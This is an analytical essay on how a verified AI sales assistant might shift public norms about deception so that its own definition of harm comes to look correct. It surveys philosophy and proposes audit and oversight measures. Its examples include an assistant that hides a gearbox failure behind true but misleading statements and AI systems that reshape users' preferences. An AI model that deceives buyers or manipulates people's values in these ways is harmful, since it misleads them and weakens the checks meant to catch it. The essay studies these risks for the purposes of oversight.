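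The critics' argument is stronger without the claim about coercion. An assistant's ability to make people accept a definition does not show that the definition is right, whether or not anyone forced them to use it. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) argues that the critical theory principle is an epistemic criterion about what people could accept on reflection. Aytac thinks this creates a tension in Williams's theory, which tries to derive political norms from politics itself. The epistemic reading helps the critics of the assistant, however, because acceptance can be poor evidence even without coercion.

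Williams says the hard part is deciding what "produced by" means. If it means only that the assistant was one of the causes, the principle would also disqualify everything people learn from teachers. A stricter reading compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Newey writes in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* that Williams asks whether people would still have accepted their rulers' legitimacy if they had not been subject to force. The equivalent question is whether people who had never used the assistant would accept its definition. They would not, because their rating would still be about 0.8. But people who have never opened a statistics textbook don't accept its theorems either, and that is no reason to doubt the theorems.

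A textbook full of false theorems would convince fewer students than a correct one, because students can check the proofs. The assistant, however, might have persuaded people to accept the opposite definition just as easily. On this reading, a source "produces" acceptance in the objectionable sense if it would also have produced acceptance of a wrong definition. This condition is what the lock-in argument's clause "whether or not the definition is right" refers to, and it can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

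### The fox and the grapes

In a fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, uses the fable against utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is sure he won't get any. Elster calls wants that adjust in this way to what is available *adaptive preferences*.

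Car buyers might stop caring about candour for the same reason, once no dealer offers it. Elster's account fits the assistant better than Williams's does, since people can adapt without anyone coercing them or planning it. The political theorist Steven Lukes described shaping other people's desires as the supreme exercise of power. Elster replies that rulers may benefit from their subjects' contentment without having caused it. Frustration is hard to live with, and people's minds relieve it without their noticing.

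To tell adaptation from learning, Elster considers a farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If moving back would be enough to make him prefer the countryside again, he had adapted, but if he would still prefer the city, he had probably learned something about it. Elster admits that the test isn't perfect, since addictions, for example, are also hard to reverse. The dealer's customers could be tested similarly by sending some of them to sellers who disclose every repair without being asked. If their rating of misleading truths climbed back to 0.8, the 0.1 was probably an adaptation.

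This would weaken the developers' case, but it wouldn't prove the critics right. The original 0.8 may also have reflected adaptation, to a world where sellers usually disclosed faults. Elster points out that if preferences simply follow people's circumstances, nobody can use them to choose between circumstances. He suggests giving more weight to people who have experienced both. In the dealer's case, these would be buyers who have dealt with both candid and evasive sellers and later found out which was which.

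Elster also proposes a test of freedom. If someone wants a thing and knows that she could have done without it, a lack of alternatives can't explain why she wants it. So if candid dealers were trading across the street at the same prices, and the public still accepted evasive answers, their acceptance would not be sour grapes, though Elster notes that it could still result from some other bad influence. The test can't be applied in the case that matters most, because near-universal adoption of the assistant removes the candid dealers.

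Elster also suggests, "quite tentatively", that people who lose options may reasonably become indifferent between things they used to rank, but should not reverse the order. His example of a reversal is a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who comes to prefer being a guard even to freedom once he is inside. The dealer's public would pass this test, because it used to rank candid answers far above misleading ones and now ranks them almost equally, which is not a reversal. However, the critics are worried about exactly this loss of a distinction.

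Contentment is a poor guide here too. Elster imagines that the Industrial Revolution raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them, leaving them more frustrated. He thinks the change could still have been worthwhile, because people no longer limited their wants to the little they could get. Likewise, if candid dealers opened and complaints about all the other dealers rose sharply, that might be progress.

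### Being glad about it later

People often decide what to do by predicting how they will feel about it afterwards, but this can lead to the wrong choice. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) considers whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she concludes that she should, which seems sensible. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way, because she would love the child and be glad she had it, yet she ought to wait until she is older.

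Harman thinks the young mother could reasonably be glad that the child she loves exists, even while admitting that it would have been better to wait. The reasoning fails because the girl doesn't love the child yet, so it isn't reasonable for her to have that preference now.

This lets the critics question the definition without claiming that the later public was fooled. Someone who built a career around the assistant and met her husband at the dealership can reasonably be glad that things went as they did, but that doesn't show that the definition was right.

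Harman still thinks that being glad of a choice later is normally evidence that the choice was the better one. Working on the paper really is better than seeing the film, and that is why she will be glad she did it. But the inference can fail. The later attitude may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Misleading evidence is the most likely problem in the dealer's case, because buyers' good opinion of the assistant rests on sales in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

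Measuring how strongly people agree wouldn't fix the developers' argument, because people can be gladder about a worse choice. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely make ends meet. If she has a fifth child, everyone in the family will be worse off, but she will love the child and find it unbearable to imagine them never existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. Likewise, people could become more loyal to a definition than they would have been to a better one.

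Beliefs may work differently from desires. Harman leaves open the principle that people should hold a belief now if they reasonably expect to hold it later, when they will be in no worse position to judge. The argument for it is that beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth stays the same, whereas what it makes sense to want can change with a person's attachments. If the public's verdict on misleading truths is a belief about a fixed fact, a good forecast that the public will come to agree with the definition would be a reason to accept it at launch. But a public that seldom finds out about hidden repairs is in a worse position to judge than one that does, so the forecast would carry little weight.

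### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments face the same difficulty when they *nudge* people by steering their choices with defaults, reminders or warnings while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) concedes in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this standard does not always give one answer.

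It works well for a heart patient who wants to take his pills and is glad of a text message that reminds him. It works less well for Mary, who will approve of whichever default health plan her employer picks. Her employer enrols her in a cheap plan with limited cover, and she likes it and has no wish to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one just as much.

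The problem gets harder when a choice changes what someone values. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) points out that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they have. A person's judgement before a decision may therefore conflict with her judgement after it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that people's own judgement gives no unique answer for such life-changing decisions, because they might be happy either way. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, notes that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it has changed their values.

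Daily contact with a sales assistant changes people much less than having a child does, but it raises the same problem if people would approve of whichever definition they had lived with.

Some outcomes do fail the standard. In another of Sunstein's examples, a cafeteria puts salad where customers will see it first, and Gretchen starts eating it and likes it. If she had disliked it, the nudge would have failed. Similarly, if people still resented evasive answers after twenty years, the definition would have failed a test that was biased in its favour. An auditor can therefore learn more from disagreement that survives long exposure than from agreement.

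When people would be content with either outcome, Sunstein recommends measuring their welfare directly or finding out what informed people actively choose. In the dealer's case, researchers could compare what buyers spend on repairs under different definitions. They could also explain to buyers how the assistant answers questions, then see how many would pay extra for a dealer who volunteers the repair history.

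It also matters whose judgement counts. Sunstein intends the standard for decisions that affect only the people who make them, and treats harm to others separately. Here, dealers choose the assistant and buyers bear the cost. Buyers with a bad gearbox are a small minority of the public, so a survey of the whole public could show broad approval of something that hurts them.

### The moral-learning objection

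The developers can fairly reply that laws on seat belts and smoking also changed the norms by which people judge those laws. Many drivers once resented having to wear a belt, and many smokers thought it absurd to ban smoking at work. Their grandchildren mostly take both rules for granted, partly because they grew up with them, and few people think this discredits the new norms.

Sunstein describes a similar change in a man called Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving. Vivid warnings make him stop, and he soon can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings caused his new opinion, which is also correct.

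If a causal history of this kind were enough to discredit a moral view, no moral education could succeed, since parents cause their children to think that lying is wrong. The public's original rating of 0.8 also had causes, probably including parents, films and jokes about used-car salesmen. Williams, who gave the critics their principle, accepts that historical conditions have largely produced everyone's political convictions. He doesn't think people should give them up for that reason, since they have no reason to end up with no convictions or with someone else's. Elster goes further and writes that changes of preference that come from learning are "positively required" by ethics.

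The objection refutes the claim that agreement counts for nothing if the assistant caused it, but it doesn't show that the public has learned anything. Williams observes that anyone who claims to know better than people in the past has a responsibility to explain how those people went wrong. This is easy for smoking, because lung cancer takes decades to appear, so smokers saw friends enjoying cigarettes for years without obvious harm. For misleading truths, the developers would need to explain what people were missing when they said 0.8. Perhaps they overestimated how much money buyers lose, or didn't realise how easily a buyer could ask another question. If the developers can say only that people got used to the practice, they haven't shown that the change of mind was an improvement.

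### How people came to agree

A better way to assess agreement is to look at how it came about. Four tests seem useful, though each can give the wrong answer.

**Would the agreement survive if people knew its cause?** Most non-smokers could learn that bans and advertising campaigns shaped their attitude to smoking without changing their minds, because they would still have the evidence about cancer. People who learned that their tolerance of evasive answers came from the assistant might reconsider it. But they might not, just as participants in the writing-assistant experiments didn't change their views when researchers explained the assistant's bias to them. So the agreement was weak if it collapses once people know its cause, but its survival may show only that opinions are slow to change. A longer discussion of the cause, with time to think about specific sales, would be a more informative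 test than a short notice.

One test is whether people who never used the system reach the same view from other evidence. Doctors, for example, could conclude from medical records that smoking was dangerous without living under a smoking ban. If people in a region without the assistant discussed a few hundred real car sales and also settled near 0.1, the assistant's influence would not be needed to explain the agreement. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because they may lack relevant experience, such as how much time the assistant saves. The comparison is fairer if researchers give them that information first.

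Later agreement is stronger evidence that the definition was right if people can give reasons that don't depend on familiarity. Someone who objects to phoning while driving can say that it causes crashes, which anyone can check. "Everyone sells cars that way" is not a reason to think the practice harmless, and "nothing the assistant said was false" only restates the definition. "Buyers have two weeks to return the car, so they lose very little" would be a real reason, and researchers could check whether it is true. People are good at inventing reasons for what they already think, and by then many of them will be asking the assistant to help, so the quality of the reasons is better evidence than the number of people who have one.

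**Could the people who were harmed object?** Smokers objected to bans publicly, and the new norm outlasted their objections. Buyers who weren't told about a gearbox repair often don't know they have anything to object to, so their silence doesn't show that they consent. Williams suggests that liberal states protect free speech in the first instance because citizens need to know whether the state is meeting its obligation to justify itself. To object, the buyers would need the repair records as well as free speech.

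On the facts assumed so far, the public's agreement about misleading truths is weak evidence that the definition was right. Most buyers can't object, the definition's defenders have offered no reason beyond the definition itself, and nobody has checked whether people who have not used the assistant share the opinion. The evidence would be stronger if dealers had to publish repair records, buyers knew how the assistant answered, and the public's rating still fell to 0.1 after open debate. It would then be fair to say that people had learned something, even if the assistant had started the debate.

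### Whether norms can make a definition correct

All of this assumes that the public can be right or wrong about what counts as harm. Philosophers disagree about whether it can, and the answer changes what norm feedback does.

According to one view, a society's norms determine what counts as harm in that society. If so, misleading truths were seriously wrong when the public rated them at 0.8 and are hardly wrong now that it rates them at 0.1, so the definition started out incorrect and has become nearly correct. An auditor who reports that the gap has closed is then reporting a moral fact, and critics can no longer say that the definition only looks right.

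They could still say that, by the norms of the time, the assistant wronged the buyers it misled in the early years. People living at the launch could also object, by their own standards, to a product that would make their grandchildren more tolerant of being misled. But once norms had changed, nobody would be making a mistake. Williams has some sympathy for this way of treating the past. He thinks it is useless to lecture past societies on their failings, as if one were "Kant at the court of King Arthur". Regulators at the launch can't withhold judgment about future norms in the same way, because their decision helps determine what those norms will be.

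The view also implies that a company that reached enough users could make almost any definition correct, and that a rival would have made the opposite definition correct by deploying it instead. This is hard to believe about the broken gearbox, which costs the same to replace whatever the public thinks.

However, norms can change how much harm a practice does, even if they don't settle what harm is. An answer misleads only if the listener draws the wrong conclusion from it. If every buyer came to know that a remark about the March inspection means "ask about the gearbox", the remark would stop misleading people, so a definition that permitted it would be less objectionable. Researchers can check this without asking for anyone's moral opinion, by finding out whether buyers who get the evasive answer still believe the gearbox is fine and still pay as much as they would for a sound car.

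A compromise is to say that harm depends on what people *would* endorse after careful reflection, which is close to the goal ARIA's programme has set for its specifications. Norm feedback then makes the definition correct only if people would still hold the new opinion after reflection. This works well if people who start at 0.8 and people who start at 0.1 would reach the same opinion. Elster says only that one could perhaps hope for this kind of convergence. If reflection mostly refines the opinions people already have, the two groups will still disagree, and the assistant will have changed the correct answer by changing where reflection starts.

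On the remaining view, whether misleading truths are harmful doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. Public agreement can then only be evidence that the definition is right, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely people are to agree with a right definition than with a wrong one. In an invented example, the definition has a 50% chance of being right before the launch. Without the assistant's influence, the public would come to agree with a right definition 70% of the time and with a wrong one 20% of the time. With the assistant's influence, those figures rise to 98% and 90%.

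| What happens | Chance that the definition is right |
|---|---|
| Before the launch | 50% |
| The public agrees, without the assistant's influence | 78% |
| The public agrees, under the assistant's influence | 52% |
| The public still disagrees, despite the assistant's influence | 17% |

Agreement under the assistant's influence raises the probability that the definition is right by only two percentage points. Lasting disagreement lowers it by much more, which supports the point about Gretchen's salad. If the assistant were equally good at winning agreement for right and wrong definitions, neither result would change the probability.

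The size of the public adds little evidence, because people under the same influence don't judge independently. If three small panels that had never used the assistant judged the definition separately and all approved it, the chance that it is right would rise from 50% to about 98%, using the 70% and 20% figures above. Such panels get harder to assemble as more people use the assistant.

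## Measuring and limiting the feedback

A survey taken years after deployment measures what people think now. To learn how much the system affected those views, an auditor also has to estimate what people would think now if nobody had deployed it, since no survey can measure that directly.

### What the public would have thought

Suppose car dealers use the assistant in some regions but not in others. Before deployment, people everywhere rate misleading truths at 0.80. Five years later, the rating has fallen by 0.30 to 0.50 in the regions with the assistant, and by 0.06 to 0.74 in the regions without it. The estimated effect of the assistant is therefore a drop of 0.24.

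The definition implies a rating of 0, so a survey of the exposed regions shows a disagreement of 0.50. The auditor should instead report 0.74, the distance between the definition and what the public would have thought without the assistant. The slow regulator, who acts only when disagreement exceeds 0.5, would reopen the definition at 0.74 but not at 0.50.

The figure of 0.74 isn't necessarily the right moral answer, since people who have never used the assistant can also be wrong. It reflects the drop of 0.06 that happened everywhere. The auditor has no reason to undo that drop, because the public may change its mind for its own reasons.

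The estimate assumes that opinion in all regions would have followed the same path without the assistant, which could easily be false. Dealers might adopt the assistant first in places where buyers complain least, and if tolerance was already growing faster there, some of the 0.24 would have happened anyway. Several surveys before deployment would show whether the regions were on different paths. A regulator could also choose by lottery which regions get the assistant first.

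Spillover is harder to deal with. People in regions without the assistant have relatives elsewhere, read the same news and sometimes buy cars across the border. Suppose the rating is 0.70 in unexposed regions that border exposed ones and 0.78 in remote ones, with equal numbers of people in each. The average is still 0.74, but the remote regions are a better guide to what people would have thought without the assistant. Using them raises the estimated effect to 0.28 and the disagreement to 0.78. Even that effect is probably too low if some influence reaches the remote regions too.

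Spillover can also make the comparison overstate the assistant's effect. If people without the assistant hear about it and object, their rating may rise. Comparing near and distant regions should reveal this too, because opinion would be stricter near the border.

### When no region is left

The lock-in argument concerns systems that most people use, and once a system is that widely used, there may be no unexposed region to compare. An auditor could extend the trend from before deployment, but after twenty years that projection is little more than a guess.

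Another option is to compare regions that use the assistant to different degrees. If the rating is 0.50 where 90% of buyers use it and 0.58 where 60% do, a straight line through the two points gives 0.74 at zero use. Extending the line this far magnifies survey errors, so if each regional survey has a standard error of 0.02, the estimate at zero use has a standard error of about 0.07. The true relationship may also not be linear, since norms can hold steady for a while and then change suddenly.

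A regulator could instead approve two definitions. Half the regions get the definition of 0 and the other half get the strict one that rates misleading truths at 1. Suppose, as in the earlier audit example, that

public mean = (1 − e) × b + e × definition,

where b is what people would think without any assistant. If opinion settles at 0.50 under one definition and 0.82 under the other, the difference between them is e, which is 0.32. That makes b equal to 0.50/0.68, or about 0.74. The auditor has recovered the missing figure although everyone uses an assistant. The trial would also test whether people move towards a definition regardless of its merits, because the two definitions can't both be right.

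This would require two proofs, and half the country would live under a definition that the developers themselves may think mistaken. Spillover between the halves would also make e look smaller than it is. Keeping a few regions free of the assistant from the start would be simpler, but people there would go without a product that never lies to them.

### Performative power

Researchers have already measured this kind of influence for online platforms. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithms. They wanted to help competition regulators, who find it hard to say what market a digital platform is in. *Performative power* is

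P = the maximum, over the actions f open to the company, of the average over people u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

Here z(u) is what person u does under current conditions, and z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the company took action f. For the assistant, z could be a buyer's rating of misleading truths, and the actions could be the definitions the developers might adopt. The measure averages the size of each person's change, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

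Because P is a maximum, the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues use this to reinterpret existing research, including a study of search advertising in which moving an advert from the second position to the first raised clicks per view by 0.0048, or 21%. The search engine's power over clicks is therefore at least that large. It is much easier to show by experiment that a company is powerful than that it is not, because the company may have a more influential action that nobody has tested.

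Competition reduces performative power. In a simple model in which people adjust their behaviour to win a company's approval, Hardt and colleagues prove that two companies with identical services can each end up with no performative power. But companies that act together regain the power of a monopoly. Five rival assistants that all follow the same certified definition of deception would push opinion in the same direction, so their effect on norms would be closer to that of one company than that of five competing ones.

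### An experiment on search results

The best measurement so far comes from an experiment on search engines. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the case depended partly on how much the order of results affects clicks. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect with a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice, and the experiment required no cooperation from Google.

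The 85 participants made 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024, almost all of them on Google.

- Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%.
- Moving it down two places cost it more than half its clicks.
- On pages with shopping boxes, the combination of a one-place drop and the presence of advertisements and boxes cost it 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so every order looked close to performatively stable. A company that checked only whether users preferred the top result would have found support for any of these rankings. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there, which suggests that it was more relevant. Trying out alternatives can therefore partly separate merit from influence, which data from a single ranking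 can't do. Similarly, if one definition of deception got much more agreement than the other in the two-definition trial, that would be some evidence in its favour.

An experiment on moral norms would be much harder to run than the search experiment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed that a rearranged page doesn't affect what a user does in later searches, so each participant could see every arrangement. Norm feedback consists of such lasting effects, so researchers would have to assign each person, or better, each region, to one version of the assistant for months or years. The participants in the search experiment were also acquaintances and other people the researchers approached directly. Clicks can also change a great deal while people's beliefs stay the same.

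### Forecasting influence before deployment

All these measurements take place after people have started using a system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict the influence in advance. They trained a model on records of users' choices from earlier recommendations, then used it to simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender. As a baseline, they used the changes that random recommendations would produce, and called them "natural".

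The researchers also trained a recommender with a penalty for moving users away from both their initial and their natural preferences. In a simulation, the penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. A broader score, which judges the recommended items by current, initial and natural preferences together, rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised recommender was optimising this broader score, so a large improvement is unsurprising. When the researchers trained the unpenalised recommender on simulated users, the forecasts overestimated its broader score, giving 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, but they still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

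This approach targets the second step of the lock-in argument, in which use of the system changes public norms. It makes the system less useful or less profitable, and it may suppress good influence along with bad. It also needs data on how people have responded to various earlier systems. Streaming services have such data, but nobody has records of how people's views on honesty change when they live with a certified assistant.

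Choosing the baseline is also a problem. Random recommendations differ from having no recommender. For the dealer's assistant, the baseline might be human salespeople, some of whom lie, and the views the public forms under their influence may not deserve protection.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* which preferences a system should serve when it can change them. They compared eight answers and found that each either permits influence that people might reasonably object to or makes the system too cautious to be useful. In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is then glad to see conspiracy theories. If the AI serves his final preferences, it should convert him. If it serves his initial ones, it leaves him alone, but it would also keep an existing conspiracy theorist from changing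 his mind. If the AI may not influence him at all, inaction is its only option in most of the paper's examples.

The most cautious proposal is that a system should act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to having no system. A public that rates misleading truths at 0.8 and one that rates them at 0.1 might both welcome an assistant that volunteers the repair history. The stricter public would probably reject one that cites the March inspection to hide the April failure, so the dealer's definition would fail this test. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this test, too, often leaves doing nothing as the only option. There may be no definition that satisfies every public that might come to exist.

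### Loosening the system's pull

A system could also reduce its own influence when people most need to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* proposes a rule for this. The strength of the assistant's influence, α, follows

change in α = −η × α × (V − E)² + r × (α₀ − α),

where V and E are again the user's values and the values that would serve her best. When she falls behind E, the first term weakens the assistant's pull. Once she has caught up, the second term returns it to its normal strength, α₀, at a speed set by r.

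In the paper's simulation of a sudden change in conditions, an assistant with constant influence held the user near her old values, while one that followed the rule let her adapt. But the second assistant's model of her stayed near her old values and pulled her back once its influence recovered. The paper's fix was to make the assistant also learn faster whenever she fell behind, though it warns that fast adjustments might make the system oscillate. An assistant with a fixed definition of harm can't use this fix, because learning doesn't update its definition.

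The bigger difficulty is that applying the rule requires knowing E. The paper acknowledges that a real system would have to rely on substitute signals, and the same feedback can distort those signals. If buyers stop complaining because they have grown used to evasive answers, a system that treats fewer complaints as a sign of less harm will keep its influence at full strength.

The paper doesn't calculate the size of this problem, but it follows from the paper's equations. This example applies the rule to the pull of a fixed definition of 0, with η set to 1 and r to 0.05. The other values are the same as in the earlier resting-point examples (a normal pull of 0.1 and a pull of experience of 0.05). As before, some of people's experience stays at 0.8 regardless of public opinion, and the rest follows it.

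| People's own experience | Opinion settles at, with constant influence | With the adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| All stays at 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Half stays at 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| A tenth stays at 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All follows opinion | 0 | 0 |

The rule helps a lot when people have plenty of independent experience, but hardly at all when they have little. It responds to the square of the gap between opinion and experience, so the correction fades quickly once experience starts to follow opinion. The rule also works the same way whether conditions are improving or getting worse. If a wave of fraud made dishonest selling normal, the rule would reduce the assistant's influence just when a strict definition might help.

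Limiting a system's influence also makes the system harder to verify. An assistant might reduce its influence by offering fewer opinions or by sending people to other sources more often, and the proof would have to cover its behaviour however often it did either.

### Expiry dates

In the last step of the lock-in argument, pressure to correct the definition fades. With an expiry date, the definition lapses after a set period unless somebody renews it, so a review takes place even if nobody is complaining.

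The timing of the first review can decide whether the definition is renewed. In the earlier case, opinion closes a tenth of its distance to a definition of 0 each year and nothing pulls it back. After four years opinion is at 0.52, and a regulator who tolerates a disagreement of 0.5 will refuse to renew the definition. After five years it is at 0.47, and the same regulator will renew it. If the second review comes five years later, opinion will be at 0.28 and the definition will pass easily. The first review should therefore come early, even though developers would probably argue that they need more time to show results.

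A review can't help much if the reviewers only ask the public what it thinks now. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems that periodically relearn a person's preferences, since the person may just restate preferences the system has already shaped. Renewing the definition could then make things worse, because developers could claim that the public has approved it twice. Reviewers can reduce this risk by testing the definition against an estimate of uninfluenced opinion, such as the 0.74 from the regional comparison.

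Expiry dates also put reviewers under pressure. If thousands of dealers depend on the assistant, a reviewer with doubts may renew the definition just to avoid the major disruption of letting the certificate lapse. A refusal to renew would be more credible if dealers had a fallback during a dispute, such as an older certified version or a rule that a human must answer questions about faults.

### Judgements recorded before deployment

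Regulators could also record public judgements before the assistant is deployed and test the definition against those. This addresses the third step of the argument, in which people assess the definition by the norms it has changed, because the recorded judgements can't drift. Collecting them takes few resources, but it can't be done after deployment.

The archive should contain people's verdicts on described cases and their reasons, not only ratings of abstract terms such as "deception", because the meaning of such terms may narrow.

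However, an archive also shuts out real moral learning. A developer who had recorded public attitudes to smoking at work in 1950 and enforced them ever since would have protected a mistake. In a more personal example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what a user named Charlie wants while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, although he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues also show that serving someone's initial preferences may not preserve them, because a person who achieves an ambition can come to regret having had it.

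An archive also doesn't cover cases that nobody had imagined, and it becomes outdated as the opinions people would hold without the system change. In the regional example, it would still show 0.80 when uninfluenced opinion had fallen to 0.74. It is therefore more useful as a warning than as a standard. If current opinion differs sharply from the archive, the developers should have to explain what people have learned since, using reasons that others can check. This would still allow a change like the one on smoking.

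### Publishing the omissions and hearing complaints

Developers could publish in plain language what the definition leaves out. For example, they could disclose that the assistant may answer a question about a fault with a true statement about something else. Users would then have less reason to assume that everything the assistant does is honest.

This would probably do little for most buyers, since explaining the bias didn't help in the writing-assistant experiments. The list would be more useful to journalists, regulators and rival developers, who could use it to decide which answers to examine. Dishonest dealers could also use it to learn what they can get away with. Developers can list only the omissions they have noticed, but readers might assume a long list is complete.

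Complaint channels protect the independent anchor more directly, provided that complaints don't pass through the system. The assistant may already have softened the gearbox buyer's complaint into one about poor communication, and another copy sorting the regulator's mail could file it that way. The buyer should be able to tell a person what happened in her own words, and that person should record it without applying the certified definition. Some complaints will be unfounded, and having people record them costs much more than automated sorting would, so a regulator will be tempted to automate as complaints increase.

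Even a good channel misses buyers who never discover that an answer misled them, and it receives fewer complaints as people become more tolerant. A regulator could avoid both problems by having mechanics inspect a random sample of recently sold cars, then asking the buyers what they had believed about their cars. If 50 of the cars had a past gearbox failure and 40 of their buyers thought there had never been one, the assistant's answers are still misleading people, even if the public has come to accept the practice.

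### Repeating the proof

Any remedy that leads to a new definition of harm requires a new proof. Recent research on statistical guarantees, which are weaker than proofs and easier to obtain, suggests that even an unchanged guarantee may need repeated checks.

The closest case to norm feedback comes from power grids. Operators need to know whether a grid would stay within safe limits if any one component failed, and software can save time by skipping checks on failures that look harmless. But the software's decisions affect how the grid runs, so past data may no longer describe it. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) tested a certificate based on historical data that was supposed to keep unsafe cases to 15% of those skipped. It worked on one test grid, but on two others the rate reached 50% to 86%. The proposed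 remedy is to check a fresh sample of cases under current conditions.

That works for a grid because a full calculation shows whether a line would overload, and the software's past decisions can't change what counts as an overload. But if auditors ask people to label new answers as deceptive or not, the assistant will already have influenced their labels, and recertifying the system on them would build the drift into the new certificate.

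This drift is also hard to detect, because the questions buyers ask and the answers they get may stay the same while people's verdicts on them change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied certificates for systems that answer only when they are confident enough, and found that monitoring caught 11.3% of small shifts in the correct answers within 2,000 checks when the inputs had not changed. After a somewhat larger shift, new labels restored most of the system's precision, but it could then answer only about half as many questions. After an even larger shift, it stopped answering. A verified assistant might face a similar choice between an outdated definition of harm and one so cautious that few people want to use the assistant.

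*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of language models that make decisions, warns that a system that declines every case commits no violations. Evaluators should therefore report how much a system does as well as how often it fails. Otherwise, an amended definition could look safer only because the assistant had stopped answering questions about gearboxes.

Developers could make a definition of harm easier to amend by proving a result for a whole family of definitions. The safe-distance theorem for automated cars already works this way, since regulators can change the assumed braking limit without a new proof. A definition of deception could similarly include an adjustable limit on how much relevant information an answer may leave out. But regulators could loosen this limit as easily as tighten it. If the assistant's influence has made the public more tolerant of omissions, a regulator could quickly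 relax the limit to match, and the proof would still hold.
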